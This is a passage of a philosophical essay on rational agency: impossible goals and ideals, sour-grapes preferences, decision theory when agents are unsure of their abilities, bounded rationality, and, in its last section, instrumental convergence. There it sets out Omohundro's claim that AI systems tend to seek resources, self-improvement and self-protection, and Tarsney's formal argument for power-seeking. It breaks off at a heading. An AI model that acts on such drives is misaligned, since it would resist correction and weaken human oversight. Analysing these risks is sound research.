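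Many recent versions of the principle leave out the words about control. Under these versions, an agent is incoherent if it intends an end, believes it will achieve the end only if it intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. If the means is impossible, the agent can become coherent only by giving up the end or the belief, or by intending something it knows it cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a separate argument for giving up the end. If the evidence shows that an agent will fail, intending to succeed is pointless, and the intention uses attention the agent could give to something else.

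Kant, however, thinks that agents must not be content with few powers. He considers a man who would rather enjoy himself than develop his talents. Kant argues that the man cannot will that everyone live like this, because a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his faculties, which are useful for all kinds of possible aims. If that is right, every rational agent wills an increase in its own capability, whatever else it wants. But the usefulness of a faculty seems to show only that agents should develop it when the benefits are worth the effort.

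### Perfect knowledge and total justice

In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan requires, among other things, that a rational aim not be "utopian". An aim is utopian if logic or the laws of nature make it impossible, if nobody can say clearly what it is, or if nobody could tell whether they had achieved it. Laudan needs some way to rule out bad aims because he treats the rules of scientific method as hypothetical imperatives, which tell scientists to use a certain method if they have a certain aim. With a bad enough aim, such rules could justify almost anything. Cíntora's *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* (1999) gives the example of a creationist who wants theories to agree with a literal reading of the Torah, and who therefore has a reason to reject modern geology.

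The requirement of clarity is so demanding that happiness, as Kant describes it, would fail it. He thinks that everyone necessarily aims at happiness, but that even the most insightful and resourceful finite being cannot say exactly what would make him happy, because that would require omniscience. Wealth might bring him envy, and a long life might be miserable. Kant concludes that reason can only give advice about happiness, such as to be frugal and polite, because experience shows that these things usually help. He does not conclude that the aim is irrational.

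Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), is stricter than Laudan about impossibility. He says a rational person has no goal that she knows she cannot reach by any feasible route, however long, and no desire that she knows is impossible to fulfil. The condition on desires would rule out even wishing for immortality, which Aristotle thought people could wish for without choosing.

The philosopher Armando Cíntora replies that Laudan has confused reaching a goal with promoting it. Laudan condemns goals that no conceivable action would promote in one passage, and goals that nobody can achieve in another. Knowing the whole truth about a subject is utopian by the second standard but not by the first. Cíntora concedes that it may be irrational to pursue something one can neither reach nor approach, but he says that giving up a valuable goal merely because one can't fully reach it is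 like a tantrum. Rationality requires people to look for the best means of reaching or approaching their goals, but those means need not take them all the way. In *Are Impossible Goals Rational?*, Cíntora (2006) adds that people must be able to approach the goal without a known limit. He calls such goals *ideals*.

Perfect knowledge fits this account well. Scientists will never know everything about their subject, but they can keep correcting errors, with no known point at which they would have to stop. Each correction is usually worth having even if no others follow. Laudan objects that we could never recognise the truth if we had it. Cíntora answers that we have fallible ways of detecting error, so we can approach the truth by eliminating falsehoods, just as we can approach wisdom by avoiding foolishness.

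But the condition about limits makes ideals depend on capability. A scientist with one year to live knows roughly how little she can still learn. On the stricter definition, complete knowledge is an ideal for science as a whole but not for her, even though she might do the same experiments for the same reasons as a younger colleague. It seems better to require only that people can make worthwhile progress, as Cíntora did in 1999.

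Progress toward total justice is harder to define. Cíntora thinks that human frailty makes total justice unattainable, but that we can come nearer to it. He objects that Laudan would have to call a Soviet dissident of the 1950s irrational for seeking a political freedom he knew to be practically impossible. But a society can come to resemble a just one more closely and still get worse. A law that lets tenants sue their landlords but does not protect them from eviction for suing may leave them worse off than they were without it. An unreachable goal therefore gives people a reason to act only if the results they can get are better than the alternatives.

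The dissident can then decide by comparing the reforms he might win with the risks of seeking them. A perfectly just society has zero probability, so it adds nothing to his expected utility. But his idea of justice can still determine how he ranks the possible outcomes. In the terms of the clinic example, justice is one of his values, and the reforms are his goals. Laudan's test is plausible when applied to the reforms, but it gives little reason to reject the value.

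Cíntora would reject this division of labour. He argues, crediting the philosopher John Worrall, that any attainable substitute for an ideal is plainly deficient. Someone who seeks self-knowledge cannot say in advance how much would be enough, and an imperfect Christian life lacks much of the appeal of a perfect one. This is a good reason not to choose a stopping point, but a weaker reason to plan for perfection, because a person can always aim to know herself better than she does now.

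Cíntora (2008), in *¿Pueden los ideales ser racionales?* ("Can ideals be rational?"), also turns Nozick's own theory against his ban on impossible goals. Nozick adds *symbolic utility* to the usual calculation, so that an act's value depends partly on what the act stands for:

value of an act = w₁ × causal expected utility + w₂ × evidential expected utility + w₃ × symbolic utility

The causal term concerns what the act would bring about, and the evidential term concerns what it would be evidence for. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. Cíntora argues that pursuing an ideal can symbolise the kind of person someone wants to be and give them lasting self-respect, which is part of a good life. One of his earlier examples is St Simeon Stylites, a fifth-century ascetic who lived on a column for decades and won the esteem of his society.

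This shows that striving can be worthwhile when success is impossible, but it also justifies too much. Suppose the weak agent has no chance of eradicating the disease, so its campaign would achieve nothing, while its clinic is worth 10. If campaigning has a symbolic value of 15 and this counts as much as results do, the agent should campaign. The same calculation could justify trying to build a perpetual motion machine, a kind of goal that Cíntora admits may be irrational. Symbolic utility therefore doesn't explain why it matters that people can approach an ideal. Simeon also can't simply make self-respect his goal because, as Cíntora observes, he and others could esteem him only if they believed he was seeking something beyond status.

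### Expecting to fail

Most ambitious goals are improbable rather than impossible. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that because intentions help people coordinate what they do, a person should be able to carry out all her plans together if her beliefs are true. Someone who intends to do what she believes impossible fails this test, but someone who merely doubts that she will succeed passes it, since her beliefs leave success open. The test does not apply to desires. A person can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that she has time for only one, but she cannot rationally intend to do both.

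Bratman then describes a case in which someone reasonably pursues two goals that he cannot both achieve. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but the games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets. He knows this, and he knows that each target is hard to hit. Trying for both seems sensible, but he cannot consistently intend to hit both. Bratman concludes that a person can try to hit a target, and even hit it intentionally, without strictly intending to hit it.

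Whether the strategy is sensible depends on the player's skill. Let *p* be his chance of hitting each target, and suppose that playing both games does not worsen his aim and that the two shots are independent. If he plays one game, his chance of a reward is *p*. If he plays both, he gets the reward only if he hits exactly one target, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Playing both would raise a weak player's chance from 0.1 to 0.18 but lower a strong player's from 0.9 to 0.18. So a player should try for both targets only if his chance of hitting each is below one half, even though every player wants the same reward.

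Some philosophers think intention requires more confidence in success than Bratman thinks it does. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, argue that intending to do something is believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. On their view, a person who expects to fail may hope or try, but does not intend to succeed. Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, defends the opposite extreme, that people can intend to do even what they believe to be impossible. He is replying to Fred Adams, who objects that this view cannot explain what makes something an attempt at one goal rather than another. If belief in the possibility of success is unnecessary, Adams argues, Ludwig could try to fly across the Atlantic merely by typing.

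One answer to Adams is that an agent is attempting whatever she would count as success and adjusts her efforts to achieve. Nothing about the Atlantic guides the typing, whereas someone who pushes a door she believes is locked may push harder if it starts to move. Even if Ludwig is right that people can have such intentions, the intentions may still fail Bratman's test of whether it is rational to have them.

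The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a borderline case. A man believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do, but he thinks there is a very small chance he could make it by bicycle. One view is that he may rationally intend to arrive on time, and another is that he may only have this as a goal. Both views allow him to start pedalling, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call his attitude.

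Sergio Tenenbaum argues instead that doubt changes the goal itself. If none of a person's means can ensure that she earns a million dollars, he says, she cannot intentionally become a millionaire, and her end can only be to try to become one. On this view, strong and weak agents that want the same thing would often have different goals, because only the strong could be sure of a means that works. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, objects that people who are really trying hold themselves to the standard of success. Someone who parties all night before a marathon may still try to finish it the next day. But if she is serious about finishing, she will rule out the party because it would make her fail, so the goal that guides her is finishing the race.

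This leaves the question of how confident people should be when the odds are against them. Optimism helps them persevere through setbacks, each of which is evidence that they will fail. But a violinist who is convinced that she will win an orchestra post has no reason to pay for a teaching certificate, and she may later need one badly. Some philosophers conclude that she should be agnostic, believing neither that she will succeed nor that she will fail, and that she should prepare a backup plan. The orchestra remains her main commitment, so she must practise and avoid anything that would ruin her chances. She plans to teach only if she fails, so until then she needs only to keep that option open, although she may give up a little practice time to do so.

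The value of a backup plan also depends on capability. Suppose getting the certificate means giving up 5 points, and that if the violinist fails, she would get 30 points from teaching with a certificate and nothing without one. If her chance of the post is 0.1, the certificate gains her 0.9 × 30 − 5 = 22 points in expectation, but if her chance is 0.9, it loses her 2 points. A violinist with rich parents already has something to fall back on and might not need the certificate whatever her chances, so telling people to believe in themselves is most dangerous for those with the fewest resources.

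### Whether ideals must be achievable

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that a person has no duty to do what she cannot do. Vallicella, in *Can What is Impossible to Achieve be an Ideal for Us?*, extends this principle from duties to ideals. He argues that the perfect calm of the Stoic sage cannot be an ideal for us, because no human being can achieve it. He also thinks that a person must be able to achieve an ideal with her actual abilities and circumstances, and that consistency with logic and the laws of nature is not enough. A marathon time may therefore be an ideal for one runner and not for another. If he is right, all agents can share an ideal only if even the weakest of them could achieve it.

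A reader objected that he aims for an errorless match whenever he plays tennis and is never discouraged, although he has never come close. Vallicella replied that errorless play is an ideal for him if he has the ability to achieve it, whether or not he ever does, but that it is not enough for it to be possible "in principle". Vallicella regards his principle as self-evident and supports it mainly with analogies, such as that a glass cannot be disposed to shatter unless it can shatter.

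The analogy is not very persuasive. A disposition concerns what a thing would do, whereas an ideal can just be a standard for comparison. A document with two errors is better than one with five, whether or not its author could write one with none. Vallicella himself says most people would be better if they were more stoic, which seems to treat the sage's calm as a standard even though nobody can reach it. "Ought implies can" is also appealing partly because it would be unfair to blame people for failing to do the impossible. But he extends the principle to things that are good to do but not required, and nobody would be blamed for failing to do those anyway.

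His stronger point is that attempts to create a classless society killed enormous numbers of people without creating one. This is a good reason to be careful about which ideals we turn into plans. But some of his other examples, such as a racially pure society, would be wrong to pursue even if achievable, so impossibility cannot be the only thing wrong with them.

The principle fits values even less well, since an agent can value a disease-free world without having a duty to end all disease. Early in the *Groundwork*, Kant makes the related claim that a good will would keep its full worth in itself even if nature gave it no power to carry out its purposes and its greatest efforts achieved nothing. He adds that such a will must be more than a wish and must use every means in its control. An agent that could help but only hopes for the best fails this standard, even though a powerless agent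 can meet it.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who could not reach some grapes decided that they were sour and stopped wanting them. This may seem sensible if rational agents fit their goals to their powers. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) made the fox a central example in the philosophy of preference. Elster calls preferences shaped in this way *adaptive*, and his worry about them is partly about justice. It is hard to justify giving the grapes to others on the ground that the fox doesn't want them, since he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he won't get any.

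The fox is right to stop jumping and so give up a goal he cannot reach. But he is wrong to conclude that the grapes are sour, because their height is no evidence of their taste. If a storm later brings the vine down, a fox who gave up only the goal and still likes grapes will eat them, but one who believes they are sour will walk past. Keeping the preference therefore has some value as long as the fox's situation might change. It may also frustrate him, which could be a reason to weaken it.

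Elster distinguishes the fox's change of mind from deliberate *character planning*. The fox's preference changes through a causal process that he neither chooses nor notices, whereas a Stoic who knows he will never be rich may set out to care less about wealth. Elster thinks the fox's process tends to make people think less of what they cannot have, while character planning tends to make them think more of what they can have. A person who deliberately learns to enjoy a quiet village life need not believe anything false about the city.

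The distinction is useful, but how a preference arose does not settle whether it is rational. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test depends on the agent's own assessment of the preference. For example, a woman who came to love gardening because an injury ended her running may look back, understand what happened, and be glad to have the preference. It would be odd to call her preference irrational just because she did not plan it. The fox would probably fail the test, because his preference depends on the belief that the grapes are sour, and he has no evidence for it.

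In *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, Costella criticises the widespread view, which she traces to Elster, that a preference can be rational only if it is autonomous. She thinks that philosophers who hold this view confuse whether a preference is rational with whether it is good for the person. Someone might have consistent preferences, plan well and endorse her way of life, and still have too little to eat.

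This possibility makes adaptive preferences a political problem. Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in southern India that had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it. A government that relied on their stated preferences would have seen little reason to provide water. Nussbaum argues that governments should instead secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, including bodily health, whether or not people have learned to do without them. Bruckner's test gives such people less protection, because they can endorse a preference on reflection when the deprivation that produced it also shaped the standards they judge it by.

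Serene Khader shares Nussbaum's concern but warns against assuming that oppressed people cannot think for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may be making a sensible bargain for her family's support, because she has few alternatives. Khader looks for preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, were formed under bad conditions, and would probably change if conditions improved. We may therefore learn a good deal about the woman's options from her choice to eat last, but very little about how much she values food. To find that out, someone would have to offer her enough to eat without making her risk her family's support.

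## How decision theory treats what an agent is able to do

Decision theorists and economists separate an agent's options from its values. On the standard view, capability affects what an agent can choose from but not how it ranks the outcomes. A woman's choice to eat last, for example, reflects her options as well as her values.

### Desirability and feasibility

In his lecture slides *Microeconomic Theory*, the economist Hannu Vartiainen (2007) distinguishes the set of all possible outcomes from the *feasible set*, the outcomes the agent can achieve. The feasible set may depend on external conditions, such as the agent's budget, but preferences rank all outcomes, feasible or not. In another set of slides, *Decisions and Market*, he adds that how desirable something is does not depend on whether it is feasible, so the fox is mistaken when he decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

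Decision theory requires an agent's preferences to be consistent. One condition is *transitivity*, which requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Yolanda, who prefers blueberries to strawberries. This preference is neither rational nor irrational by itself. But if she also prefers cherries to blueberries, she ought to prefer cherries to strawberries.

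Another condition is that an agent's choice should stay the same when it loses options it would not have chosen. Suppose an agent could end the disease, build the clinic or do nothing, and would succeed at whichever it chose. If it would build the clinic, then when it cannot end the disease, it should still build the clinic rather than do nothing.

If an agent picks exactly one option from every set, and removing an option it didn't pick never changes its choice, then its choices are transitive. Suppose it picks A over B, and B over C. When it has all three, it cannot pick B, because it would then pick B over A once C was removed. It cannot pick C, because it would then pick C over B once A was removed. So it picks A, and it must still pick A over C once B is removed. The agent therefore chooses as if it had a consistent ranking and always took the highest-ranked option available.

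These conditions apply to every agent, but they place almost no limits on what it values. Three outcomes form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of preference, leaving out ties. Two are inconsistent because they are circular. The other six cover every possible ranking of the outcomes, including those with the disease as the best. All rational agents could therefore meet the same conditions without sharing a single value. Weak agents also have fewer opportunities to break the conditions, and an agent that only ever has one option cannot break them.

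The separation between what an agent values and what it is able to do is less clear when the value of an outcome depends on the alternatives. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest will take an apple from a bowl of two but will not take the last one. This seems to violate the condition that removing an option the agent would not have chosen should not change its choice. The usual reply is that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two. But if any change in the options could create new outcomes, no choice could ever violate the condition. The theory therefore needs a judgment about which differences it is reasonable to care about, so it is not quite as neutral about values as it seems.

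### Acts that an agent may fail to perform

The philosopher John Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argues that the usual theory goes wrong when agents are unsure what they can do. The theory gives an act A the expected value

EV(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

where U(O) is the value of an outcome and P(O | A) is its probability if the agent performs A. The formula ignores the possibility that the agent will be unable to perform A. Pollock calls the assumption that agents can perform any act they consider *action omnipotence*. Suppose you would enjoy going to a film more than reading at home, but you can get there only by bus, and there is a 50% chance that the buses are on strike. The strike is clearly relevant to your decision. But it does not affect the expected value of going to the film, because that value covers only the cases in which you go.

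For a numerical example, suppose failure is worth 0 and trying costs nothing.

| Act | Value if performed | Chance of managing it | Value weighted by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |

If the agent ranks the acts by how valuable they would be once performed, it will choose A and almost certainly fail to do it. If it also considers its ability to perform them, it will choose B.

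The clinic example avoided this problem because its option was to *run a campaign*, which either agent could do, and failure was one of the possible outcomes. If the option had been to *eradicate the disease*, it would have been worth 100 to both agents, and under the theory the weak one should have chosen it. So the theory's recommendations are sensible only if we describe the options correctly.

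Pollock argues that decision theory cannot be limited to acts that agents are certain to be able to perform, because there are no such acts. Even simple bodily movements can fail. Suppose you can choose now between $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes and $100 for wiggling your right one, which is paralysed and may not recover in time. Ranking the movements by their value if performed would favour the right finger, even if it will probably still be paralysed.

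Evaluating decisions doesn't solve the problem either, because a decision can have consequences of its own. A man's decision to run for Congress might anger his wife, even though she would be excited once he was running. Pollock thinks her anger is irrelevant to whether he should run. People also sometimes decide to go shopping and then get distracted all afternoon. That possibility lowers the value of the decision but has no bearing on whether they should go.

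Treating options as things an agent can try to do is more promising. If you are certain you can move your left finger, you should try to move the right one only if the attempt has more than a 0.1 chance of succeeding. But people cannot always try. If I burn a wooden block in front of you and then ask you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. If I only tricked you into thinking I had burned it, someone else could paint it, but you still could not try. And if the block has burned but you believe it is in front of some paint sprayers, you can try to paint it by turning them on. What you can try to do therefore depends on your beliefs. Since people always decide before they act, they can never be certain that they will still be able to try when the time comes.

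Pollock's own solution changes how we evaluate acts. Multiplying the value of success by its probability works in the table only because failure is worth 0 and trying loses no points. Someone who fails to move a boulder with a pry bar still gets tired and may injure his back. If trying A loses 3 points whether or not it succeeds, the attempt is worth 0.05 × 100 − 3 = 2 points. Subtracting the 3 before multiplying would give 0.05 × 97 = 4.85, which is too high because it leaves out the points lost when the attempt fails.

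He also allows for the chance that the agent will be unable to try an act. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Act A would get you another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Act B would certainly get you another $1. Only the extra $10 from A depends on your being able to try it, so we should halve only that amount. A then adds $5 on average and B adds $1, so A is the better choice. If we halved the full $20 you could have with A, it would seem to be worth $10, less than the $11 you would have with B, and we would wrongly choose B.

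One more correction deals with acts that are possible only in fortunate circumstances. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill in a lottery. You could try to turn the bill around in your hand only if you had won, but turning it around would not make you any richer. Pollock therefore compares trying with doing nothing in the cases where the agent can try:

expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing | can try A)].

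"Do nothing" here means performing none of the alternatives. Pollock proves that ranking acts this way is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try to do A if you can try to do A" by their ordinary expected value. In the $10 example, the policy for A is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15, and the policy for B is worth $11.

The repair leaves the agent's values unchanged. Success at A is still worth 100 to an agent that has almost no chance of it, and strong and weak agents use the same formula. But an agent must now estimate its own abilities before it can rank its options, and it may estimate them badly.

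### What counts as an option

Any such formula also needs a list of options to compare. A cure for cancer two weeks ago would have been extremely valuable, but nobody can now choose to have found one. Brian Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, proposes three requirements for the list:

- *Ability:* if something is an option for an agent, the agent is able to do it.
- *Belief:* the agent also believes that it is able to do it.
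- *Same mind, same options:* agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

Hedden imagines a hiker, Jane, who comes to a fast-flowing creek. Her best option is to wade across, and she is able to, but the water is mid-thigh deep and she seriously doubts she could make it. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. Her double, Twin Jane, has the same beliefs and desires but is not able to cross. If their options were whatever they were able to do, Jane ought to cross and Twin Jane ought to go home, although neither could tell which of them she was.

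Options also cannot be whatever agents *believe* they can do. That would imply that Twin Jane, if she were confident that she could cross, ought to do something impossible. If options were what agents *know* they can do, the twins would again have different options, because only Jane could know that she was able to cross. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions it is able to make. On Bratman's view, people can decide to do anything unless they believe the decision would be ineffective. If this is right, which decisions they can make depends only on their minds.

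On Hedden's account, if Jane and Twin Jane are both confident that they can cross and crossing seems best, both ought to decide to cross. Twin Jane will fail, but she will not have been irrational. On Bratman's view of decisions, a hiker who wrongly believes she would fail cannot decide to cross, so rationality does not require her to. A false belief that she is weak therefore limits her options as much as real weakness would. Hedden also thinks his account has the advantage of including the good and bad effects of the decision itself. For example, the would-be congressman has to live with his wife's anger whether or not he ends up running.

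Justis Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that Hedden's requirements of ability and of the same options for the same minds would leave everyone with no options:

1. Any agent could have an exact mental duplicate who is about to die, for example because a bus is about to hit her.
2. The duplicate has no time to do anything, since even making a decision takes time.
3. So, by the ability requirement, the duplicate has no options.
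4. If agents in the same mental state must have the same options, the original agent has none either.

Koon keeps the ability requirement and gives up the claim that agents with the same minds have the same options. An agent's options then depend partly on the outside world, and the agent can always be mistaken about them. Hedden could reply that agents with the same minds *normally* have the same options, which is enough for most decisions. But Koon argues that this would not favour treating decisions, rather than simple bodily movements, as options, because people often know which movements they can make at least as well as they know which decisions they can make. He suggests that an option is a combination of very small movements, one for each muscle or mental faculty that the agent consciously controls. Setting off for Damascus with the left foot is therefore a different option from setting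 off with the right.

If Koon is right, an agent that overestimates its powers lacks some of the options it thinks it has, and it ought to choose the best of those it really has. The twins may have the same options on the bank, since both can step into the water, but not once Twin Jane starts to lose her footing. Koon admits that his account has an awkward consequence. In one example, a man believes he can invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, an imp would prevent him from deciding to invest. If he freely buys the tickets, he has done what he ought to do, because that was the best option he really had, even though he thought he could do better. Koon accepts this because he thinks Hedden's view is worse. Hedden holds that the demands of rationality do not apply to the man at all, so he would not be irrational even if he chose the woodchipper.

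In *Objects of Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) thinks that any ordinary description of an option is likely to say too much or too little. Describing an option as "raising your arms" says too much, because it implies that you are not paralysed. The option might then seem attractive only because you wish not to be paralysed, which is no reason to raise your arms. Describing it as a decision to raise your arms avoids this problem, but descriptions of decisions can say too little. Schwarz gives the example of a marksman who controls his posture so finely that he can choose between thousands of ways to hold his rifle. "Deciding to shoot at the target" fits too many of them.

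Schwarz represents each available choice by a label that does not describe anything. The agent learns from experience what tends to happen when it makes that choice. For example, a robot might expect a command to move it left with probability 0.8 and leave it where it is with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, it might change both probabilities to 0.5, but the command is still the same option.

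On this account, being wrong about one's powers is usually like being wrong about anything else. An overconfident robot assigns too high a probability to moving left, and it can correct its estimate by watching what happens. Twin Jane's mistake about her legs is the same kind she might have made about the depth of the creek, and if she is confident, she may rationally start to cross. The account fits the clinic example, but it fits less well when something interferes with the choice itself, as the imp does. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only to agents with full control over their decisions.

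None of these accounts requires Jane and Twin Jane to have different values. The accounts can differ on whether Twin Jane ought to enter the water, but all are consistent with her wanting to get across as much as Jane does.

### Limits on thinking

An agent with a good list of options may still be unable to work out which is best. Herbert Simon pointed out that real people and organisations have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian (1995) write in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that Simon worked mainly on *satisficing*, in which an agent deliberates until it finds a solution that meets a preset standard, its *aspiration level*. They add that the best aspiration level can be calculated for some problems.

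Suppose an agent is looking for a site for its clinic. It inspects one site at a time, and each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points. If the best site so far is worth *r*, one more inspection will improve on it by (100 − *r*)²/200 points on average. The agent should continue as long as this is more than the points it loses by inspecting. An agent that loses half a point per inspection should hold out for a site worth at least 90, while one that loses 8 points should accept anything worth at least 60. So even if two agents value every site the same way, the one that finds it harder to search should settle for less.

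Working out this level also takes time and requires knowing how good the sites are likely to be. I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that rational agents should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberating. Russell and Subramanian object that deciding how much to think can be harder than the original problem. An agent could also decide how long to spend on that decision, but this would take still more time.

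One proposal is to compare whole programs instead of individual decisions. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a given machine and environment if it does at least as well there as any other program the machine can run. By this standard, a chess program that finds a decent move before its time runs out is better than one that would eventually find the perfect move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. The designers can look for the best program in advance, so the machine does not have to look for it during the game.

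Limits on thinking can change which strategies are rational for agents whose values stay the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. If players without such limits play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for them to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian report a theorem by Neyman that simple enough players, with limited memory, can have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

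Pollock later tried to work out a theory of decision for agents with limits like these. In *Thinking about Acting*, he asks what he should do given his actual cognitive limitations, not what he would do if he were an ideal agent. One difficulty is that a complete plan for life would have to cover too many situations. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) considers an agent that notices only 300 features of the world, each either present or absent. It would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

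The same numbers make it impossible to store a complete ranking of outcomes. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, suggests that agents instead store a numerical value for each simple feature and add these values up when they need to compare situations. They also need to store exceptions, because the value of a combination is not always the sum of the values of its parts. For example, ice cream is less appealing straight after a dill pickle. Such an agent can still have preferences over outcomes it will never be able to bring about, but it works them out only when it needs them.

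Agents that make smaller plans have a different problem, because they can usually improve a plan by adding to it. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices, and the first is closer. Going to the first office is better than going to the second, but going to the second *and* recharging the battery may be better still. Going to the first and then recharging is better than that. If an agent can always add something else worth doing, no plan is best. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) therefore recommends that agents keep a *master plan*, which combines all their smaller plans, and change it whenever they find an improvement. He describes this kind of decision-making as a process that never ends, rather than a search for the best answer.

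Under all these proposals, agents should use a procedure that suits their limits. "Use the best procedure you can run" seems to be a single principle for everyone, just as Kant's principle about means applies to people with and without a compass, but the best procedure could differ greatly between agents, and some of these procedures might not meet the consistency conditions. An agent that compares its options two at a time has 120 sets of three to check for circular preferences if it has 10 options, and more than 166 million if it has 1,000. If circular preferences would rarely cause it trouble, the best procedure it can run may leave some of them uncorrected.

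An agent also may not be able to tell which of its procedures is best. Someone who knows that she needs to draw two arcs can follow Kant's principle by drawing them, but the advice to use her best method is little help if she does not know how to make a decision. The principle is more useful to a designer comparing programs than to an agent that has to choose. All agents' procedures can be judged by it, but agents with different capabilities may have to follow different norms when they choose. Nor does this standard give agents their first values, since a procedure can be best only relative to some set of values.

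Defenders of expected utility theory can reply that their theory is also a standard and was never meant as a method. Schwarz points out that people do not consciously calculate expected utilities whenever they choose, and that there is no reason to think they should. But judging each act separately can give a different verdict from judging the procedure that produced it. The best chess program that a small computer can run will sometimes miss a winning move. Playing that move would have been better, but any program that found it on the same computer might lose more games overall.

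## Theorems on power as a goal that serves most other goals

Rules for choosing well may lead agents with very different values to seek the same means, even though the rules don't settle what an agent should want. Money and knowledge are useful both for curing diseases and for committing crimes. If some means serve almost any end, rational agents could have a good deal in common without sharing a first value. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to prove which means these are, and their main candidate is power.

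### Means that everyone needs

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, and protect themselves and their utility functions, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. He called these tendencies "drives". Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis makes a similar claim but uses the term "instrumental values". According to *Instrumental succession*, Bostrom avoided "drive" partly because it suggests human-like desire.

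In 2008 a blogger called Roko proposed that we adopt as ultimate values whatever a large majority of agents would pursue as a means to their other goals. He called these "universal instrumental values" and thought them more objective than the usual lists of human goods, such as life, health and consciousness. If he was right, his proposal would be a way to find first values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied that no action appeals to every possible mind. Whatever a green button does, there could be a mind whose only aim is not to press it. Most minds might still press a button that gave them free energy, but he thought that an agent that valued such things for their own sake would forget what they were for. He argued that because nearly every agent finds it useful to travel, Roko's agents should end up driving around with no destination. An agent that came to value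 trained staff for their own sake might keep training them and never start its campaign against the disease.

Yudkowsky also questioned why it should matter what most agents seek. An agent that wants only paperclips has no reason to change its values when it learns that most agents seek energy, even if that is an objective fact. Roko later accepted that the criticism was largely correct.

Carl Shulman raised a different problem, using the example of one agent that wants as much pleasure as possible and another that wants as much suffering as possible. Each wants power for agents with its own aims, and would prefer all agents to be weaker if that served those aims better. Roko answered that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. But then the agents share a value only in a loose sense, because each wants power for itself and so they want different outcomes.

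Power is not always scarce in this way. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has complete power over the pizza. Once they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person's power limits another's.

### Power as a set of lotteries

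Tarsney also offers a general way to define power mathematically. An agent follows a path through a *decision tree*, a diagram in which some branching points are the agent's choices and others are chance events with known probabilities. Every path leads to one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and this set of probabilities is a *lottery*. An agent's power depends on which lotteries it can get by choosing a plan.

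In the clinic example, both agents can build the clinic or do nothing. The strong agent can also run a campaign with a 0.6 chance of making the region disease-free, while the weak agent has an option with a 0.01 chance. The strong agent can match that 0.01 chance by running its campaign with probability 1/60 and otherwise doing nothing, since 0.6/60 = 0.01. It can therefore get every lottery the weak agent can get, and others, which makes it more powerful on the simplest of Tarsney's definitions.

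Tarsney supposes that an agent's utility function is drawn at random, to find out what agents would choose if we knew nothing about their values. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, exclude no range of utilities, and have zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, chooses at random between equally good options, and is certain that its utilities will not change.

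A simple example shows why such an agent might seek power. Suppose it can turn left and get one outcome, or turn right and choose from *k* other outcomes. Suppose also that the utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have zero probability. Each of the *k* + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and it turns right unless its favourite is on the left:

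probability of turning right = k/(k + 1).

This is 1/2 if there is one outcome on the right, 2/3 if there are two, and 0.99 if there are 99. An agent whose favourite is on the left still turns left, however many outcomes are on the right.

Each extra option also adds less value on average than the one before, so agents with the fewest options gain the most from another. If utilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of *k* outcomes is worth k/(k + 1) on average. A second option raises this average from 0.5 to about 0.67, but a hundredth raises it only from 0.99 to 0.9901.

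### When agents converge

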